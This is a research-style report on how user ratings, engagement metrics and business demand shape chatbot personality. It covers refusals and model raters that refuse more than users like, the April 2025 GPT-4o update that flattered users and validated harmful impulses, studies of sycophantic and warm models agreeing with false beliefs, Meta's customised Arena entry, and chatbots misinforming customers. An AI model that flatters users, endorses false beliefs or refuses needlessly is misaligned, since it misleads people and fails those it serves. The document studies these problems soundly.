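In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score came from an unreleased experimental chat version. Users who compared the two found the Arena version much chattier, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules and tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

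Correcting for length and formatting had lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so much of its advantage over the released model came from something else. LMArena's early analysis pointed to tone as well as style. The two versions may also have differed in answer quality, so the drop from second to 32nd does not measure the effect of chattiness alone.

### How voters treat refusals

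Refusals are the constraint that users meet most directly, and Arena voters penalise them heavily. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons, using software he trained to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to help with something harmful, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than ordinary answers.

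Ethical refusals also did significantly worse than technical refusals. Voters therefore seem to object to more than the lack of an answer, perhaps because an ethical refusal implies that they asked for something wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of request. Voters penalized ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. Some voters evidently accept a refusal when they can see the reason for it.

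Chatbots usually give ethical reasons for refusing, which voters dislike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified refusals by the reason given and found that 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. Few contained an apology or other softening language. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the same share of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason.

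A company can reduce the penalty without dropping the constraint. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs. The best approach was partial compliance, giving general information without actionable details. For example, a chatbot asked how to pick a lock might explain how locks work but give no instructions for opening one. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

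The type of response also explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motive explained less than 0.1%. People therefore judged a refusal much the same whether or not the imagined user meant harm. This is a reason to be careful about using ratings to set limits, because a constraint may protect someone other than the rater.

People may even prefer a false answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment on how users respond to refusals, participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants who received refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who received none. A company that trained on such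 ratings alone could teach its chatbot to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The effect also depends on who does the rating. Companies often use language models as raters because they are cheaper than paying people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But Pasch found that model raters penalised refusals notably less than people did, so a company that relies on model raters could end up with a chatbot that refuses more often than its users would like.

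Voters dislike refusals, but most users seem willing to put up with some in exchange for better answers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how people choose between models when some may refuse. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still held larger estimated market shares because their answers were better. The weaker open-source models competed mainly for risky requests. These shares come from a statistical model of free votes, not from sales.

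### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of ratings misleading a company is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model whose removal users would protest later that year. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It began releasing this one on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

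OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users can also give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

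Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and most checks on the combined model were encouraging too. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy either. The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update that users liked. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

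By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded from early usage, feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's written instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said sycophantic conversations could be unsettling and cause distress.

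Users seemed to like the update in a test but complained about it within days of its release. Flattery may be pleasant at first and grating with repetition, or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most users were content. OpenAI published neither the test results nor the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. It also withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to learn whether flattered users would have stayed longer or left.

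The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the problem as a technical mistake. It is still unusually strong evidence that a company can follow its users' ratings and produce a chatbot it does not want to sell. OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems such as hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Whether people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

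In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the appeal of agreement directly. They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

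The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight exchanges. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

| Outcome in the live conversations | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
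|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morality | 9% higher |
| Intention to use it for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that one had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |

The approving chatbot did better on every measure a company would probably collect, but it left people less willing to apologise or change. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

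In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also tested friendliness separately from agreement by writing each reply in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply or whether they intended to return, while agreement raised both the ratings and the intention to return. People seem to reward being told they are right much more than they reward friendliness, at least when they seek advice about conflicts.

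The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned more than a liking for being endorsed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills this gap. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

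People who chose the most popular chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity. A company that simply trained its model to win the most votes would overlook the preferences of the 45.4% who chose one of the other two chatbots.

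Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a limit to this preference in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Before deciding, some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and others talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The more sycophantic version supported the choice a participant was already leaning towards in 77% of its arguments, compared with 62% for the ordinary one.

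Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on the rating scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. This last measure is stronger than a stated intention because the researchers acted on some participants' choices. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that users don't want ever more flattery. Participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin, 5.6 points, so they cared more about having a better model than a more agreeable one.

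The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one. People may like agreement, as they like friendliness, only up to a point, and ordinary chatbots may already be close to it. The studies also covered different topics, and someone may want support more after a quarrel than when choosing an investment.

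The effects on behaviour also differed. Advice from the ordinary chatbot moved people who were leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured each person's own side. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted the reverse. People apparently learned from the facts and counterarguments that the chatbot still mentioned. With the more sycophantic version, most of this convergence disappeared.

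Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Training on ratings may therefore have made all models tend to agree with users without strengthening that tendency over time.

### The accuracy cost of training for warmth

A chatbot can be warm and still contradict the user, but training for one trait may change another. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts. They trained each model on the rewritten answers, then tested it on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and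 medicine.

When users simply asked a question, training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rose to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

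Standard tests could easily miss this loss of accuracy. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and only the smallest model scored lower than before on a broad test of knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

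Later studies have mixed results. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found modest declines on the same test of knowledge in every model it trained. But Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that training on those conversations causes the declines, whatever the tone of the answers. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the three models.

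| Test | Before training | After training on original answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models lost about as much accuracy when the tone of the training conversations was left unchanged. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that these conversations were too different from the test questions, so the models lost some of their earlier abilities. This is a serious objection, but it does not explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate after training on the same kind of conversations. Model size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the cold models were all much larger. Any such training may make small models less accurate,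 while larger models may lose accuracy mainly when trained for warmth.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment suggests that warmth itself still does some harm. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the test questions. This time, warm answers had little effect on factual accuracy, but honesty scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. The honesty test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief.

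Matching the tone to the task worked better. In another version of the training data, answers were direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The honesty scores were 42%, 51% and 62%, all higher than with uniform warmth. Written instructions had a similar effect. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm all the time lowered its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to save warmth for emotional subjects produced the best score of any instruction tested. A developer can apparently keep much of the warmth that users like while losing less accuracy, although sycophancy remained high in all of these models.

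### Agreeable but not unpredictable

On this evidence, users give higher ratings to a chatbot that complies with requests, takes their side and has a pleasant manner, which is almost the opposite of Bing's hostile Sydney persona. Some people enjoyed Sydney, and some participants in the experiments chose the challenging chatbot, but preference training tends to follow the majority. The bland, agreeable manner that many users complain about may be partly a result of other users' ratings.

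Ratings are a much weaker measure of unpredictability, because each vote compares two answers once. A voter cannot tell whether the winning model would give a similar answer tomorrow or after an update. Voting can also hide unreliability, because a vote does not record how bad the losing answer was. Suppose one chatbot writes a slightly better answer than its rival six times out of ten and a useless one the other four times. It wins 60% of the votes, and a chatbot that is always a little warmer than the rival could win the same share. A visitor to a voting site may not mind, but a business that sends thousands of answers to its customers would have to deal with the useless 40%.

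## Usage, retention and payment

Most people neither protest about chatbots nor vote on their answers, but companies' usage records include them. These records show that people use general assistants mainly for practical help. Companionship and role-play make up a small share of messages, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a great many conversations.

### What people use general assistants for

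In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard University sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher had to read them. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% for information and 24% for help with writing. The table shows some narrower topics over the whole period.

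| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% |

The 1.9% is only a rough measure of companionship. It would include someone who wanted advice on apologising to a sister, and it leaves out friendly small talk, which has its own category. The sample also excluded users under 18, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. People may be especially likely to delete intimate conversations or opt out to protect them, so the true share could be higher. Even 1.9% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages people sent ChatGPT each day in June 2025 is about 50 million messages a day.

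Chatterji and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 estimate by Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues think made his ranking unrepresentative. People are probably more likely to write about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that helped with a spreadsheet.

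Claude's users show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as "affective", meaning that people had them for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

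These figures are low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so people who want that have a reason to go elsewhere. The study also left out requests to write stories and fictional dialogue, and it counted conversations rather than time spent, so a two-minute exchange has the same weight as one that lasts all evening. Anthropic noticed that longer coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

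More recent figures are higher, but they use broader definitions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. This category included questions about careers, health and money, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled since 2025. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations, concerned relationships.

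OpenAI's newer data suggest some growth. According to a *Washington Post* article republished by Newsday, the share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI calls "self-expression" more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9%. That category includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, so it can't be compared with the 1.9% in the earlier study. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also found a gradual rise in messages in which participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, although they much more often treated it as an assistant or adviser. Role-play accounted for 43% of the companion use and mental health for 24%.

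OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and that practical guidance, writing and information remain the leading uses. If anything, this understates practical use, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals generally manage and excludes business accounts and the company's coding product.

### Why polls give much higher figures

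In a May 2026 poll by the *Washington Post* and Elon University, published that September, 27% of American adults said they used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. This is more than ten times the share of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages.

The first difference is the definition, since the poll counted people who had used a chatbot to entertain themselves. That detail is easily lost when others repeat the result. Boles, for example, describes the 27% as people who use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) gives the full breakdown for the 1,000 people who qualified. Multiplying each share by 27% gives a rough figure for all adults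 who use the internet.

| Use in the past six months | Share of those who qualified | Approximate share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

People could choose several uses, so the same person may be counted in more than one row. Since 10% of adults had asked for personal advice, the share with any use more personal than entertainment must be between 10% and 27%.

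Other polls fall within or close to that range. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, compared with about four in ten who used them to search for information. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A July 2025 AP-NORC poll, reported by Cheddar, found that just under two in ten respondents had ever used AI for companionship. More people may have reported companionship than emotional support because companionship can mean a single idle chat.

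The second difference is that polls count people, while the usage studies count messages or conversations. Suppose 100 people each send 700 messages in six months, roughly the average for ChatGPT's weekly users in mid-2025. If 27 of them each send 50 personal messages, about two a week, that makes 1,350 personal messages out of 70,000. In this example, 27% of people use the chatbot for personal matters, but only 1.9% of messages are personal.

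Neither measure shows how much the personal use matters to people, but the Elon University poll asked about this more directly. Of those who qualified, 45% called AI just a tool, 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Elon University (2026) reports that 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, while 36% would not miss it at all. These figures imply that about 6% of adults, or well over ten million people in the United States, would miss it a lot.

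The poll also asked whether people had changed their chatbot's manner. Only 16% had chosen personality traits for it, 28% had told it how to treat or respond to them, and 55% had not customised it at all. The respondents already used AI socially or for fun, so the figures suggest that even in this group few want a personality enough to design one. Some of the others may have liked the chatbot's default manner.

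The main purpose people give for using a chatbot can also be a misleading guide to how they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a separate study with the same title, compared what people said about their chatbot use with conversations they had donated. Among those who did not name companionship as their main purpose, 47.8% had at least one conversation in which they treated the chatbot as a companion. The market may therefore not divide neatly into customers who want a companion and those who want a tool.

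### Live tests of engaging chatbots

Usage records show what people do with the chatbots they have, but not how they would respond to different ones. Companies can find out by running A/B tests on their customers. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published unusually detailed results.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a small language model trained on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then trained reward models on users' behaviour instead of on ratings. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply or press a button to get a different one, and a third whether the user would both continue and accept. For each message,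 the chatbot wrote four possible replies and sent the one that scored highest.

The team gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
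| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in retention are relative, and Chai did not publish the actual percentage of users who stayed. If 10% of users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, for example, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third versions could easily be due to chance.

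Of the chatbot versions tested, the one that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. A user may write several more messages because the chatbot is fascinating or because they have to keep correcting its misunderstandings, and only the fascinated user is likely to come back. The paper's summary links a rise in retention of more than 30% to conversations that were up to 70% longer, but in the 30-day test, the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only about 17%.

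Another of Chai's tests suggests that people dislike bad replies more than they value brilliant ones. Users could rate replies from one to four stars, and 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened them by 1.2%, which could be due to chance. Even on an entertainment app, there seems to be a commercial reason to make a chatbot reliably decent. Speed mattered too, as an artificial two-second delay shortened conversations by about 6%.

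None of these tests isolated personality. The reward models may have favoured jokes, flirtation or simply replies that made sense, and Irvine and colleagues did not report which. Coherence was a concern with a small model in 2023, but current models rarely write nonsense, so the same method might now change a chatbot's manner more than its coherence.

Meta ran similar tests more recently on social chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a model that the company refined partly by predicting engagement. In seven-day tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in depth, which presumably mean how many people used the chatbots and how much each person used them.

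Over the same period, the share of instructions the models followed, including those that define a character, rose from 59% to 85%, and violations fell from 27% to 6%. This shows that a company can make a social chatbot more engaging and easier to control at the same time. Meta changed several things together, so the results do not prove that users stayed because the characters had become more consistent. A week is also too short to tell whether the extra engagement lasted.

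The closest thing to a live test of unpredictability also comes from Chai. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Each model could see the whole conversation, including the others' replies. Over 30 days, new users spent more time with the blended chatbot than with any of the three models alone or with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and more of them came back.

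Lu and colleagues think the blend was more engaging because its replies were more diverse. If so, some users spend more time with a chatbot when its replies vary. However, the three models also had different strengths, and a good reply from one could make up for a bad reply from another. To separate these explanations, Chai would have needed to compare the blend with a single model of equal quality but less variety. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven, because Chai had tuned its own three models for this kind of conversation. The paper also gives two sizes for the test groups, 5,000 and at least 10,000.

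Chai tested new users who had never used any of the three models on its own, so its result does not necessarily conflict with the anger of ChatGPT users who discovered that OpenAI was switching models mid-conversation. Those users had chosen GPT-4o and knew its manner well.

### Reach, time and revenue

General assistants have far more users than companion apps, and even American adults who want company from a chatbot seem mostly to use a general assistant. When Rainie and Husser asked people who used AI for social purposes or entertainment which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT and 27% Gemini. Only 1% named Character.AI, although 8% had used it in the past six months. The survey did not list Replika or Chai and left out teenagers, so it probably understates the reach of companion apps.

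People spend more time per day on companion apps than on general assistants. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025, and its executives put average use at more than an hour a day. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each sent an average of fewer than four messages a day in summer 2025. Messages can't be converted directly into minutes, but four messages usually take less than an hour.

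People have also kept using ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues tracked the total number of messages from the earliest group of users, including any who had since left. The total declined somewhat during 2023, began to rise again in late 2024, and was higher than ever by mid-2025. They attribute the growth to more capable models and to people gradually finding new uses for them. GPT-4o was the default model for most of that time, so its warm manner may also have contributed, but the data cannot be used to separate the effect of its manner from that of its abilities.

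ChatGPT's mobile app earned about 14 times as much per month as all companion apps combined, based on estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures. It estimated that companion apps earned about $82 million through the app stores in the first half of 2025, or roughly $14 million a month, and that ChatGPT's app earned about $1.35 billion from January to July, or $193 million a month. The real difference is probably larger, because many people subscribe to ChatGPT through its website and businesses pay separately.

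These totals do not show what ChatGPT's subscribers were paying for. Wu cites an Appfigures estimate that the app's revenue rose by 22%, to a then-record high, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. The rise is weak evidence that people were paying for the model's personality, because those who subscribed that day had barely used it. They were paying for what they expected, and OpenAI had also advertised new abilities with images and sound.

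A group of customers can account for very different shares of an app's usage time and its revenue. Suppose an app has 1,000 users. Of these, 950 use it for five minutes a day, and 10% of them subscribe. The other 50 talk to it for two hours a day, and 60% of them subscribe. If all subscribers pay the same price, those 50 users account for about 56% of the time spent on the app but 24% of its subscription revenue.

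| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 950 | 50 |
| Total minutes per day | 4,750 | 6,000 |
| Share of minutes | 44% | 56% |
| Number of subscribers | 95 | 30 |
| Share of subscriptions | 76% | 24% |

The heaviest 5% of users account for more than half the minutes of use but less than a quarter of subscriptions. If the company made its chatbot less affectionate and lost half of these users, it would lose 28% of its minutes but only 12% of its subscribers. The loss would therefore look much more alarming in an engagement report than in its accounts.

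Heavy users may be worth even less than their subscriptions suggest, because every reply costs money to produce. At half a cent a minute, a heavy user costs the company $18 a month and a light user 75 cents. On a $20 subscription, it keeps $2 from a heavy user and $19.25 from a light one, and it loses $18 on every heavy user who does not pay. A company that sold advertising or charged for each message would value heavy users more, since it would be paid for the extra time.

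The example is invented, but it shows why a count of people, such as OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, doesn't measure how much those people used the product or paid for it. It also suggests why companies that run companion apps and those that run general assistants might value the same user differently. Someone who talks for two hours a day is the typical customer a companion app is built for, while a general assistant with a flat fee may earn more from someone who asks three questions about a tax form.

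### Pi and Grok's companions

Two companies have tried to make personality the main attraction of a chatbot meant for more than companionship. Inflection AI launched Pi in May 2023 as a kind and supportive companion that would also give advice and information. The company said that by March 2024 Pi had a million daily users and six million monthly ones, that the average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and that about 60% of each week's users returned the next week.

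That last figure may overstate how well the product kept new users. Suppose 100 newcomers and 100 regulars use a chatbot in the same week. If all the regulars return but only 20 of the newcomers do, the weekly return rate is 60%, even though 80 newcomers have left. Chai's measure, the share of new users still active on day 30, avoids this problem.

Later in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and the company then shifted to business customers. Pi was free, so nobody tested whether its users would have paid for a pleasant personality. Inflection also had to pay to train its own models while competing with OpenAI and Google, which had more money and offered tools for work that Pi lacked. The long conversations are good evidence that some people enjoyed Pi, but what happened to Inflection is mainly evidence that the company did not quickly turn this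 enjoyment into a business that could cover those costs.

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, at first for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character who became more intimate as the user kept talking. Unlike Inflection, xAI charged for access, but the subscription also included its most capable models, and it had released a new one, Grok 4, days earlier. A rise in subscriptions that month could have come from either the companions or the new model.

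The Elon University poll gives a rough idea of Grok's popularity ten months later. Among people who used AI for social purposes or entertainment, 19% had used Grok in the past six months, but only 3% used it more than any other chatbot. If flirtatious characters had mass appeal, this is one of the groups in which Grok should have done best. However, the poll did not ask about the companions, and a small number of enthusiastic subscribers could make them profitable without showing up in a survey of 1,000 people.

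Even strong results for Grok would not have shown that people wanted its personality. Grok is built into the social network X, which gives it an existing audience, and xAI has promoted it as a chatbot that will discuss what others refuse to. Some users may have come for fewer constraints and cared little about its personality.

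## What businesses and developers buy

Inflection shifted from consumers to businesses in 2024, and much of the industry's revenue has since moved the same way. Businesses ask for some kinds of predictability, such as fixed model versions and output that other software can read. But in surveys they rank security and cost at least as high, and some want a chatbot with a strong character. Many people assume that businesses are the main source of demand for predictable chatbots, and Roose partly blamed business customers' caution for how bland chatbots had become.

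### The business share of revenue

At the start of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August, business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than the company had forecast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Anthropic depends on businesses even more. Before the company published its accounts, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimated that businesses provided about 80% of its revenue.

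*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from those accounts that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and that about 250 brought in more than $10 million. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. That works out at roughly $1.7 billion each. Anthropic may therefore give more weight to what a few companies want from a model than to what millions of subscribers want.

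A revenue share shows who pays, but is weak evidence of what they are paying for. If a start-up builds a companion app on OpenAI's models, its payments count as business revenue, even though its customers use the app for its personality. Much business use also involves little conversation. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, notes that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses the business version of Claude for work other than coding. A company would need more than 11,000 such users to spend $10 million a year.

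### What buyers say they look for

Surveys of buyers rarely mention predictability by name. Executives' main concerns are security, cost and model accuracy, according to IDC's *Enterprise AI for Competitive Advantage in a Data Driven World*. In an older survey, from 2024, Scale AI found that the top three reasons for evaluating models were performance, reliability and security. Reliability is the closest of these to predictability, but a reliable model, one that usually gets the job done, may do it in a different way each time.

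Some buyers require a product to be secure before they consider anything else. Simpplr's *CIOs evaluating enterprise AI platforms*, based on interviews with technology executives, describes a digital bank that stopped evaluating a popular search product because the seller could not promise to keep customer data out of its model training. A financial services firm in the same interviews scored products on ten criteria and ranked security and access permissions first, ahead of the AI's abilities.

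Buyers also want to be able to explain what a system did. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, reported in ITdaily's *CIOs feel pressure to prove and defend AI results*, 85% said a lack of traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects. These buyers need records more than identical answers. For example, a bank could accept some variation in how a model words its loan decisions if it could show a regulator the reasons for each one.

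Price has become more important as models have improved. AI Spectrum India quotes a chief information officer who said that for most tasks "all the models perform well enough now". OpenAI's finance chief told shareholders that business customers now look at "cost per unit of intelligence". Bills can also be unpredictable. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

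All of this evidence consists of stated preferences, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Dataiku, which commissioned the Harris Poll survey, sells software for managing AI systems, so it benefits if executives worry about traceability. The surveys also didn't require respondents to make trade-offs, so when an executive calls both accuracy and cost essential, we can't tell how much more the company would pay for a model that makes half as many mistakes.

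### What incidents have cost

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said they could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot had said, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

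The sum was trivial for an airline, although the ruling attracted worldwide attention. The tribunal imposed no fine and did not order Air Canada to withdraw the chatbot, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case is also an odd example of unpredictability, because the chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to everyone who asked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the ruling did not describe the chatbot's technology. A chatbot that repeats a mistake consistently is predictable, but it could cost a company much more than one that makes the mistake once.

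The parcel company DPD had a problem with version stability in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in London who could not get useful information about a missing parcel, persuaded its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an update from the previous day and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. It lost the use of the tool for a while and drew some widely shared mockery, but there were no reports of damages or a fine.

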